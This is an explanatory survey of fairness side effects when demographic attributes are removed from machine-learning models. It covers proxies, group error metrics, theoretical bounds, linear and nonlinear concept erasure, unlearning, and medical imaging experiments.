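# Fairness side effects of removing demographic attributes from trained models

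## What is removed, and how harm to a group is measured

Attribute removal is any step that aims to stop a trained model from holding or using a sensitive attribute. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age, dialect or accent, on which unequal treatment raises a moral or legal concern. Developers remove them to prevent bias, protect privacy or meet a deletion request. Removal can cause the model to make more errors for people who have the attribute, or make them appear less in its output. It can also leave them better off or much as they were. The model's average score is a poor guide to which of these happened.

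Suppose a speaker whose recordings helped train a speech recognizer withdraws her consent, and the company runs a procedure to make the model forget her. Afterwards, the recognizer can no longer transcribe her speech. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome in a laboratory experiment. After one common method was applied, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) rose from 8.90% to 99.61% for the forgotten speakers, but fell from 7.69% to 6.57% for speakers absent from the training data. A company that tested only the second group would have concluded that its product had improved. Several other methods in the same experiment left the recognizer about as accurate for the forgotten speakers as before, so the damage came from the method rather than from forgetting itself.

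### Where removal acts

Removal can act on an input column, a model's internal features, its training data or outputs, the signal itself, or particular people's records.

The simplest way to remove a demographic attribute is to delete its column from the training data, which fairness researchers call unawareness. A lender, for example, drops sex from its table of applicants and trains on what remains. A stricter version, suppression, also drops every column that correlates strongly with the attribute. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that even unawareness sometimes removes information that the prediction needs.

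A neural network that works on photographs or sentences has no demographic column to delete. It turns its input into internal features, which are long lists of numbers, and the attribute may be spread across many of them. Concept erasure edits these features so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. Methods differ in how they compute what to remove. The usual check is a probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains to guess the attribute from the features. This check does not measure how well the finished system treats anyone. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) relays a warning from Weng and colleagues that removing sensitive attributes from general-purpose medical features could harm the models built on them, particularly for historically marginalized patients. Weng and colleagues would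 therefore test the final diagnostic model rather than the features. Their warning is an argument about what may happen, not a measured loss.

Filtering removes text or images, either from the training data or from the model's output. The people who write the filter may have no demographic attribute in mind. A blocklist, for instance, bars any passage that contains certain words, usually to keep out abuse. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such lists also prevented speech about race.

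Other methods transform the signal before it reaches the model. Voice anonymization alters a recording to hide who is speaking while keeping the words. For text, Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests rewriting a user's message into "standard" dialect before a language model processes it, but concedes that researchers have not extensively tested how faithful such rewriting is. An editor can delete a gendered word from a sentence or mask a face in a photograph, but cannot cut an accent out of a recording in the same way because, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a voice carries words, identity, accent and mood in the same stretch of sound.

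Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular people's records instead of an attribute. The records to be removed form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. The procedure changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The natural comparison is a second model trained from scratch on only the retain set. Deletion requests need not mention race or accent, but if the people who send them happen to share one, removing the forget set also removes some of that group's data.

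Speech researchers also use "unlearning" in a different sense. In *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the aim is to omit an opted-out speaker's words from a meeting transcript, so the result that made the recognizer fail in the opening case would count as success. The main measure is how many of that speaker's words still appear. An empty transcript would score perfectly on this measure, so the evaluation also reports transcription errors for the remaining speakers.

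### Why a deleted column is not a deleted attribute

A proxy is a feature that reveals the attribute indirectly. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain that a name in a résumé reveals gender on its own, while a browsing history reveals it only when its entries are combined. Sharma, who works at a lender, adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Removing the column for sex from a census table that fairness researchers often use leaves a column for family relationship, and one of its values is "Husband". Some proxies are not recognizable to people. Ferrante and Echeveste report that image models can identify race from an X-ray.

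One way to find out how much the remaining columns give away is to train a classifier that predicts the attribute from them, which is what Ceccon and colleagues do. The trouble with a single overall score is that a column can reveal nothing about most people and nearly everything about a few. Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing value in a column and compares it with a threshold. The threshold takes some care. By Bayes' rule,

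odds of membership, given the value = B × odds of membership in the whole population,

where B is how many times more common the value is among members of the group than among everyone else. Suppose a company treats a column as a proxy once some value makes membership 95% certain. For a group that is half the population, this requires B = 19. For a group that is 3% of the population it requires a B of about 614, so a column could point strongly at a small minority and still pass. Sharma fixes B instead, and lets the percentage vary with the size of the group.

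Dropping the proxies as well tends to reduce accuracy, because they usually also carry other information that helps the model predict. Sharma gives the example of a model that uses Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for one census category, "some other race alone", whose members made up 11.7% of the data but about 29% of the people without a high-school diploma. Education also predicts income, and removing it lowered the model's AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner) from 0.896 to 0.887. An adjusted version of the column, which revealed less about race, kept between 51% and 89% of what education had contributed. These figures are for everyone together, so they don't show whether the small loss was spread evenly or fell on the group the deletion was meant to protect.

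### Counting errors by group

Measuring harm to a group requires error rates for each group, and there is more than one kind. In an example with invented counts, a model screens 1,000 people for an illness. The developers then remove a sensitive attribute from the model and run it again on the same people.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
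| People | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Of whom ill | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Ill, but model answers "healthy" | 20 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| **False-negative rate** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy, but model answers "ill" | 80 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share to whom model answers "ill" | 17.8% | 13.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 93.3% | 88% | 88% |

The false-negative rate, which studies of medical models often call the underdiagnosis rate, is the share of ill people the model misses. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags as ill. Accuracy across all 1,000 people rises from 88.8% to 92.8%, but the false-negative rate in group B doubles. Measuring accuracy separately for each group does not reveal this, because group B's accuracy stays at 88%, with four more missed illnesses and four fewer false alarms.

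Accuracy is particularly weak evidence when the condition being detected is rare. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that for a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, a model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99% of the time. Average accuracy can also hide harm to groups after unlearning. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested what happens to other groups when an image model forgets one. The method with the highest aggregate accuracy on the retained data (82.75%) also had the worst score for shifting damage between groups.

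Two formal criteria recur in this literature. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, Y the truth and A the group. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive decisions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, meaning that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both among people who are ill (y = 1) and among people who are healthy (y = 0). In the table, the model satisfies equalized odds before the removal, since in both groups it misses 20% of ill people and flags 10% of healthy people. It fails demographic parity, since it flags 24% of group B and 17.8% of group A. After the removal, that difference shrinks from 6.2 percentage points to 2.7, which a developer who tracks demographic parity would record as progress, but the model no longer satisfies equalized odds.

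This conflict is general. A group's rate of positive decisions equals

(share who are ill) × (1 − false-negative rate) + (share who are healthy) × (false-positive rate).

If two groups have the same error rates, the difference between their positive rates is the difference in how common the illness is, multiplied by (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate). For the model in the table, before the removal, this is 8.9 points × 0.7, or 6.2 points. The product is zero only when the illness is equally common in both groups or the model's answer is unrelated to who is ill. So, as Lin and colleagues put it, whenever the underlying rates differ, a useful predictor cannot meet both equalized odds and demographic parity, and somebody has to choose between them. For a disease that really is more common in one group, equalized odds is usually the more sensible choice, because demographic parity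 would make the model miss ill people in one group or wrongly flag healthy people in the other.

### When a gap closes

The group error gap is the difference between two groups in a stated error rate, and fairness methods usually aim to reduce it. Ferrante and Echeveste describe a model that works better for one group than for another. Replacing a growing fraction of its predictions with coin tosses steadily shrinks the gap until the model performs at chance for both groups and is "absolutely fair while also useless". A model that declares everyone healthy also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly.

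Leveling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to it most strongly where accuracy has value in itself, as in cancer screening, because there a less accurate model misses more people with cancer. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on face images and found that they lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-served, though the best-served group lost the most. Their explanation is that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any error gap in the training data for a fairness penalty to correct. The gap appears on new images, where a penalty applied during training can most easily narrow it by making the whole model worse.

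Results differ for tabular data, at least in the one large comparison. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-mitigation methods on 44 prediction tasks, including income, credit and recidivism. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate (one minus the false-negative rate) rose by a large amount in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, while the privileged group's fell by a large amount in 25.0% to 62.5%. Such a transfer between groups calls for a different moral argument than a loss from which nobody gains.

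Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, turn the distinction into a test by comparing each group with itself: a method does no harm if every group's error is no higher under the new model than under an ordinary one. If a method fails this test, the disadvantaged group may have gained while the other lost, both may have lost, or the gap may have widened. Two of their results on skin images show that the gap can narrow whether patients are served better or worse. On one collection, a training penalty on differences between groups cut the gap between younger and older patients from 4.11 to 3.07 points of AUC, but AUC fell for both groups, from 84.67 to 82.57 for the worse-served group and from about 88.8 to 85.6 for the other. On another, randomly distorting the training images, which uses no information about groups, cut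 the gap between lighter and darker skin from 2.92 to 2.51 points, and AUC rose for both groups, from 88.39 to 90.15 for the worse-served group and from about 91.3 to 92.7 for the other.

A gap alone does not show which group gained or lost. That requires each group's own rate before and after the removal. The "before" model also needs to be a good one. Tan and colleagues found that many debiasing methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model, so a method can look harmless, or even helpful, merely because it was compared with a poor model. Equal rates can also mislead. Ferrante and Echeveste note that people with less access to care tend to see a doctor later, when a disease is more advanced and easier to detect, which makes the model's performance for that group look better than it is.

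### When a group goes missing

If a filter has removed a dialect from the training data, or a chatbot no longer produces the word a community uses for itself, there may be no wrong answer for an error rate to count. Representational erasure covers these cases, in which a group, its dialect or its identity words become rare, distorted or absent in a model's data or output. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) distinguishes it from unequal distribution and describes two forms: omission, where the group does not appear at all, and a subtler loss, where the group appears with a dominant group's symbols in place of its own. Concept erasure, by contrast, is an operation that engineers deliberately perform on a model's features. Liu and colleagues left machine-unlearning papers out of their review because "erase" there refers to a technical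 operation, not a harm.

Absence is harder to establish than error because it requires an idea of what should have been there. One earlier definition uses the phrase "lack of adequate representation" but leaves "adequate" undefined. Liu and colleagues define erasure as de-emphasizing a target relative to a better alternative, one that draws on the same knowledge and does less to repeat an unjust pattern. By this definition, a summary that omits a person's nationality erases nothing if the original article never gave it, but a summary with the phrase "officer-involved shooting" may well erase something if the article made clear that police officers shot the man. Most of the dispute is over which alternative to choose. Liu and colleagues question a study that compared each country's share of the world's English speakers with how readily a language model names that country, because it is unclear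 why the two should match.

Engelmann and Susser doubt that accuracy is the right standard. Members of a group disagree about what an accurate portrait of them would be, and an accurate portrait can still help to keep them in a low position. Engelmann and Susser would instead ask whether a depiction lets people take part in society as equals, which is a better question but much harder to measure. Attribute removal partly avoids this problem because the edited model can be compared with the original. Researchers can see that a filter has halved a dialect's share of a model's output without knowing the correct share, but whether this harmed anyone is still a judgment about the people who speak it.

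## Mathematical results on who bears the cost

Before training a model, one can prove mathematically that removing a sensitive attribute must reduce accuracy for some group. In simple cases, one can also prove which group will lose accuracy.

### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose a medical test gives everyone a score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common in two groups. Group A makes up 80% of people and group B 20%. The people who have the condition are those who score above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B, so 50% of group A and 60% of group B are ill. A model that is given each person's group can use these two cutoffs and make no errors.

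Now the developers remove the group, so the model has only the score. Scores below 40 and above 50 are still easy, but between 40 and 50 everyone in A is healthy and everyone in B is ill. A single cutoff t in this range wrongly flags the members of A who score between t and 50, and misses the members of B who score between 40 and t:

overall error = 0.8 × (50 − t)/100 + 0.2 × (t − 40)/100.

The overall error rate falls steadily from 8% at t = 40 to 2% at t = 50, so the best single cutoff is 50. All of the remaining errors are in group B, where 60% of people are ill. The model misses one in six of those ill people, or 10% of the whole group.

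A model that counts all errors equally sets the cutoff that suits the majority. Among 10,000 people, each point on the scale holds 80 members of A and 20 members of B. Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 49 would find 20 ill people in B but wrongly flag 80 healthy people in A, which would increase the total number of errors. More data or a more flexible model wouldn't help, because two people with the same score must get the same answer. The test works as well for B as for A, since it separates ill from healthy people perfectly in both groups, though at different scores.

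If the groups are equal in size, the overall error is 5% at every cutoff between 40 and 50, so accuracy no longer determines which group the errors fall on. A cutoff of 50 puts them all on B, and a cutoff of 40 puts them all on A. A cutoff of 45 gives each group an error rate of 5%, but A's errors are false alarms and B's are missed illnesses. If A is even slightly more than half of the population, the most accurate cutoff is 50 again, and all the errors fall on B. B's error rate stays the same as its share of the population shrinks further, but its errors become harder to see in the overall rate. If B were 3% of the population, one in six of its ill members would still go undetected, while the overall error would be 0.3%.

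The result also depends on counting a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed illness counts as more than four times as bad, the best cutoff jumps to 40. The model then makes no errors in B but wrongly flags a fifth of the healthy people in A, so removing the group attribute harms the majority.

### The lower bound on the two groups' errors

At every cutoff between 40 and 50, the two groups' error rates add up to 10%, which is also the difference between their illness rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that no method can get a lower total if the features it leaves contain no information about the group.

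Write p for the share of a group that is ill (its base rate) and r for the share that the model flags. If 60% of a group is ill and the model flags 50%, it must have missed at least 10%. In general, a group's error rate is at least |p − r|. If the features carry no trace of the group, any model built on them flags the same share of both groups, so r is the same for A and B. Therefore

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − r| + |p_B − r| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

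The last step holds because going from p_A to p_B by way of r can't be shorter than going directly.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference, whatever the architecture or the amount of data. The bound doesn't show which group. As Zhao and Gordon note, it weights both groups equally whatever their size, so the overall error can be small while the minority's is large, as in the cutoff example. Partial removal relaxes the bound. If the shares of the two groups that the model flags may differ by D, the two error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus D.

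The bound is only a minimum, so removing the group attribute can increase error even when the bound is zero. Suppose half of each group is ill, but high scores indicate illness in A and low scores indicate it in B. The base rates are equal, so the bound is zero. But at any score, a model without the group attribute must be wrong about one of the groups, and the two groups' error rates always sum to 100%.

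Zhao and Gordon also tested removal on census data from 1994, where the task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000. In the data 31.0% of men did, and 11.3% of women. They trained a network together with an adversary, a second network that tries to predict sex from the first one's features, and penalized the first network whenever the adversary succeeded. They report the sum and the difference of the two groups' error rates, from which each group's own rate follows:

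| Weight on the penalty | Difference in share predicted to earn $50,000 (points) | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Both groups lost accuracy, and women's error rate rose by more than half. The bound did not require this, since it only set a minimum of 19.7% for the sum of the two error rates under full parity, and the ordinary model's rates already summed to 27.5%. The last increase in weight, from 5 to 50, looks particularly wasteful, since it cut the difference by 0.4 points and added about three points to each group's error rate.

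Their paper also shows that the difference between two groups' error rates cannot exceed the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the difference between the groups' feature distributions, and the share of people for whom the best rule for one group disagrees with the best rule for the other. Removing group information from the features shrinks only the second quantity. In the cutoff example, the noise and the feature difference are already zero, but the two rules disagree about the 10% of people who score between 40 and 50. With a cutoff of 50, the error rates differ by exactly 10 percentage points. Making features independent of the group therefore brings error rates together only if the same features should lead to the same decision in both groups.

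A milder method avoids the bound by removing information about group membership separately among ill people and among healthy people. This lets the model flag more people in the group with more illness. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) takes this approach and points out that equal error rates, unlike equal positive rates, do not rule out a perfect model.

### Linear erasure step by step

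Many concept erasure methods edit a model's features so that no linear classifier can tell the groups apart, which is a weaker goal than removing all information about group membership. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The features place each person at a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the weights define a direction in that space. Only a person's position along that direction affects the classifier's answer.

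Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, deletes such directions one after another:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and call its list of weights w.
2. From each person's features x, subtract the part that lies along w. The new features are x − w(w·x)/(w·w), and the classifier's weighted total is now zero for everyone.
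3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited features. If it still beats guessing, delete its direction too, and repeat until no classifier does.

In one experiment, researchers tried to remove the distinction between male-associated and female-associated words from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Over 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same edited embeddings still reached 85.0%.

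Each round of the iterative method deletes a dimension that may also have held something useful. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the line between the two groups' average positions hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the iterative method and disturbed the relations among other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss (the kind normally used in training), if and only if every group has the same average features. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point, and replacing a group's varied outputs with their average never increases a convex loss. If the groups share one average point, this replacement gives everyone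 the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the features and the attribute.

The LEACE method (short for least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the features, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average of everyone's features, W is a "whitening" matrix that rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and P keeps only the part of a vector along which the whitened features vary with the attribute. The method centers and whitens a person's features, finds the part that lies along the group difference, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two groups, this comes to

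r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The fraction is a single number that measures how far a person lies toward one group's side, and the formula moves the person back by that amount along δ.

LEACE deletes one dimension fewer than the number of categories. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, it deleted 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection deleted 360 in 20 rounds and still had not completely hidden that information.

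Even the smallest overall change to the features can be a large change for a particular group. In the cutoff example, suppose a model has two features, the test score and a marker for membership of group B. The rule "score + 10 × marker above 50" makes no errors. The average score is 50 in both groups, so LEACE leaves the score unchanged and sets everyone's marker to the same value. The best remaining rule is the single cutoff at 50, which misses one in six of the ill people in B.

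### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee of linear erasure applies to the data used to compute the edit, to linear classifiers, and to the population as a whole.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what is left when these limits don't hold. The study applied LEACE to features that four vision models computed from face photographs, for 85 pairs of facial attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other stood in for a sensitive attribute. On the data used to compute the edit, a linear probe for the sensitive attribute scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. An audit that tests a linear probe on the original data will therefore always pass, even if the features still reveal the attribute.

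The erasure guarantee covers only the population as a whole, and this limit matters more for fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that even when a classifier can't recover gender across a whole dataset, it can still recover it among nurses alone. Their remedy was to train each round's classifier on members of a single profession. *LEACE* may show the same weakness in its experiment on predicting people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender cut the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates across professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased features, the gap rose back to 0.158. These gaps don't show whether the worse-served gender gained anything from the erasure.

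He and colleagues prove that the weakness is unavoidable. If the attribute and the task label go together in the data, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both in the whole population and among people with the same label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. Their argument also shows who pays. Suppose a linear diagnostic score is on average d points higher for ill people than for healthy people, in both groups. A group's average score is then the average among its healthy members plus d times the share who are ill. Erasure makes the two groups' averages equal, so

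healthy average in B − healthy average in A = −(p_B − p_A) × d.

If 60% of group B and 50% of group A are ill, members of B score d/10 lower than members of A with the same state of health. A single threshold will therefore miss more ill people in B, where the illness is more common.

They turn this shift into a forecast. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, and erasure does nothing except shift them, the chance that an ill person from the higher-prevalence group ranks above a healthy person from the other group is

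Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where β is the difference in base rates, Δ is the distance between ill and healthy people within a group in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a score with an AUC of 0.90 within each group, a base-rate difference of 10 points lowers this chance from 0.90 to 0.88. A difference of 77 points lowers it to 0.62. The reverse comparison, between ill people from the lower-prevalence group and healthy people from the other, becomes easier.

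The 77-point case comes from real data, although the attribute is not demographic. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to train detectors for a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has already had treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Its chance of ranking an untreated collapsed lung above a clear image fell from 0.89 to 0.81, but for treated collapsed lungs the chance fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. A small neural network lost only 0.021 of AUC overall, since it could still use signal that the linear detector could not. Few diseases differ in prevalence by close to 77 points between the sexes or between racial groups, so the loss from this mechanism should usually be much smaller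 for those attributes.

Erasing the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung cut the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. A determined attempt to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis succeeded about equally often after either edit. The advantage was specific to strong associations. Across the 85 pairs of facial attributes, most only weakly linked, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. Subtracting each group's average difference directly made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than it had been in the unedited features.

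### When removal helps

Whether removal helps depends on the population the model is used on. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) analyze this with a causal model in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They study fair representation learning, which trains a network so that its features are independent of the sensitive attribute. They divide the information in an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership. They call a dataset "unbiased" if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. A dataset can be biased in this sense without being unfair, for example if a disease is more common in one group.

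Group features can become informative in three basic ways. The disease may look different in the two groups (a presentation disparity), perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later. It may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity). Or doctors may label the same disease differently in the two groups (an annotation disparity).

Jones and colleagues call removal effective if it takes out group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if the remaining features still contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label. An ordinary model that has trained properly ignores useless information, so removal can be effective only if the group features were informative in the training data. It can be harmless only if they are uninformative in the data on which the model is used. If both sets of data come from the same distribution, removal can't be both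 effective and harmless. The proof assumes that the ordinary model ignores useless information, but a model with too little training data may not. Jones and colleagues accept that removal could then help by steering the model away from noise.

Removal helps in a modified version of the cutoff example. Suppose that illness actually begins at 50 in both groups, but the clinic that supplied group B's training records diagnosed everyone above 40. A model with access to the group learns a cutoff of 40 for B. At another hospital, this model wrongly flags 10% of group B, a fifth of the group's healthy members. A model without access to the group learns a cutoff of 50, because A's records outweigh B's, and makes no errors. The training data are identical in the two versions, so no calculation on those data can show which version is true.

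Jones and colleagues tested their analysis with 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, with sex, age, race or skin type as the attribute. When the training and test images came from the same source, removing the attribute left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for both groups. The researchers then biased one group's training data by blurring half of its images of ill people, dropping them, or labeling them as healthy, and tested the models on unaltered images. Removal improved the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognize from the image, and the other group then kept its accuracy. Where the group was hard to recognize, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, probably because the method damages features needed for the diagnosis when there is no separate group signal to delete.

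Removal therefore seems to help only when the attribute is a shortcut that will stop working once the model is in use and its signal can be separated from the signal for the task. Even then, the experiments provide little evidence about missed diagnoses, because Jones and colleagues compared accuracy rather than false-negative rates.

When group membership carries real information, a developer can use it instead of removing it. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues train a separate classifier for each group, which would recover the two correct cutoffs in the cutoff example. But a classifier trained only on a small group may overfit and do worse than one trained on everyone, so their method compares the two on held-out data and uses the group's own classifier only where it is at least as accurate. This protects small groups as long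 as the held-out data resemble later patients and the system has each patient's group at diagnosis.

### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Neural networks can recover an attribute after linear erasure, so researchers have tried to hide it from them too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends nullspace projection. Its method trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, moves each person's features to the boundary where the prediction is 50–50, and repeats with a new network. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. Keeping fewer dimensions hides the attribute better but preserves less of everything else, and they say no single number of dimensions is best for all purposes.

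One of their datasets is a balanced set of tweets in African American English and mainstream American English, labeled happy or sad. If happy tweets are equally common in both dialects, the Zhao and Gordon bound is zero, so this dataset can't show the cost that arises when base rates differ.

The most extensive comparison comes from Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*. Their method also follows a neural network's predictions, but it moves features only in directions in which the features of real inputs nearby already vary. The idea is that such moves do less damage to other information. For text, they tested 13 language models and three concepts, one of which was gender, for 39 combinations. They set a limit on how much accuracy a second task could lose, and measured how far above guessing a new neural-network probe could still predict the concept:

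| Method | Points above guessing, second task loses at most 1 point | Combinations within limit | Points above guessing, second task loses at most 5 points | Combinations within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 38 of 39 | 13.7 | 39 of 39 |
| Projection to a neural network's boundary | 9.5 | 37 of 39 | 9.4 | 38 of 39 |
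| MANCE, strongest version | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |

Gender was the hardest concept to remove, because the second task was to predict a person's profession, and many professions are mostly male or mostly female. The strongest version of MANCE reduced gender prediction to guessing in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, and in 12 when it could fall by up to five. The best earlier method did so in none at either limit.

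These results show progress at hiding an attribute, but they leave open who is harmed, since the loss on the second task is averaged over everyone. The cutoff example loses two points on this measure, well within the five-point limit, even though one in six of group B's ill members goes undiagnosed. The results are also probe measurements, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, and a different probe might recover more of the attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless developers know in detail how the data were generated.

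### What the theory cannot settle

Developers can measure some of what these results depend on by comparing recorded base rates and testing how easily a model recognizes the group. He and colleagues show that developers can also forecast the performance loss from linear erasure. On the facial attributes, the forecast AUC loss from comparisons between the groups was, on average, within about 0.003 of the actual loss.

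The training data can't show whether the link between group and label will still hold for the people the model later serves, or whether the labels were right in the first place. Most of the disagreement about race in clinical risk models is about these two questions. Experiments on a particular image model can help distinguish a shortcut from overlap, but they don't show how common each is.

Existing benchmarks don't show whether removing demographic attributes helps on real-world data. Most of them split one dataset at random into training and test data, so a misleading correlation in the training data is just as useful in the test, and the benchmark is very unlikely to show a benefit from removal. Other studies add a bias to the training data and test on data without it. These conditions favor removal the most, but the researchers designed the bias themselves. Jones and colleagues explain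 that a better test is hard to build because it needs biased training data and unbiased test data from the real world, and anyone who had the unbiased data could simply train on them.

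## Experiments that erase attributes from image models

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained standard image networks on chest X-rays from three American collections, covering more than 240,000 patients, to predict whether each patient identified as Black, White or Asian. The networks recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on collections they had not trained on. Networks also predicted race from X-rays of the hand (0.91) and neck (0.92) and from mammograms (0.84). The work appeared in a journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

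The researchers looked for a simple explanation but found none. A model given only a patient's body mass index had an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, close to chance, and one given only the patient's disease labels had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. Removing information about bone density from the images left the AUC at 0.94 or above.

In their experiment most relevant to attribute removal, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race while keeping the rest frozen. The new layer scored 0.86. A diagnostic model's features may therefore reveal race even if its developer never mentions race. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if such a model misread the scans of Black patients, radiologists looking at the same scans would have no way to notice.

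Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got a weaker result from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals, but their race predictions were much less accurate and did not transfer well. The networks seemed to guess race from other traits that differed between racial groups in the patient population. The amount of demographic information there is to remove therefore depends on the type of image.

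A model's features can reveal a demographic attribute even if its diagnoses don't depend on it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that if a disease is more common in one group, features that track only the disease will still contain some information about the group. Removing all information about the group would therefore remove some information about the disease. They don't conclude that all demographic information is useful, since every ordinary model they trained encoded more of it than the diagnosis required. Testing whether removing it helps patients requires erasing it and examining the resulting diagnoses.

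### Erasing age, sex and race from chest X-ray features

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE, the one-step linear method from the previous section, to erase demographic attributes from image features. They computed the features with large pretrained models from the chest X-rays of 15,000 patients in CheXpert, a public Stanford collection, and trained a small neural network on them to detect disease. They then erased sex, race and age group together from the features, retrained the network, and compared underdiagnosis rates, meaning the share of X-rays with a recorded abnormality that the model labeled "No Finding".

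The ordinary system missed illness more often in patients under 40 than in the reference group, patients aged 60 to 80. With features from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from scientific papers, erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With features from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on radiology images, it cut the gap from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure also lowered the average AUC across diseases by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

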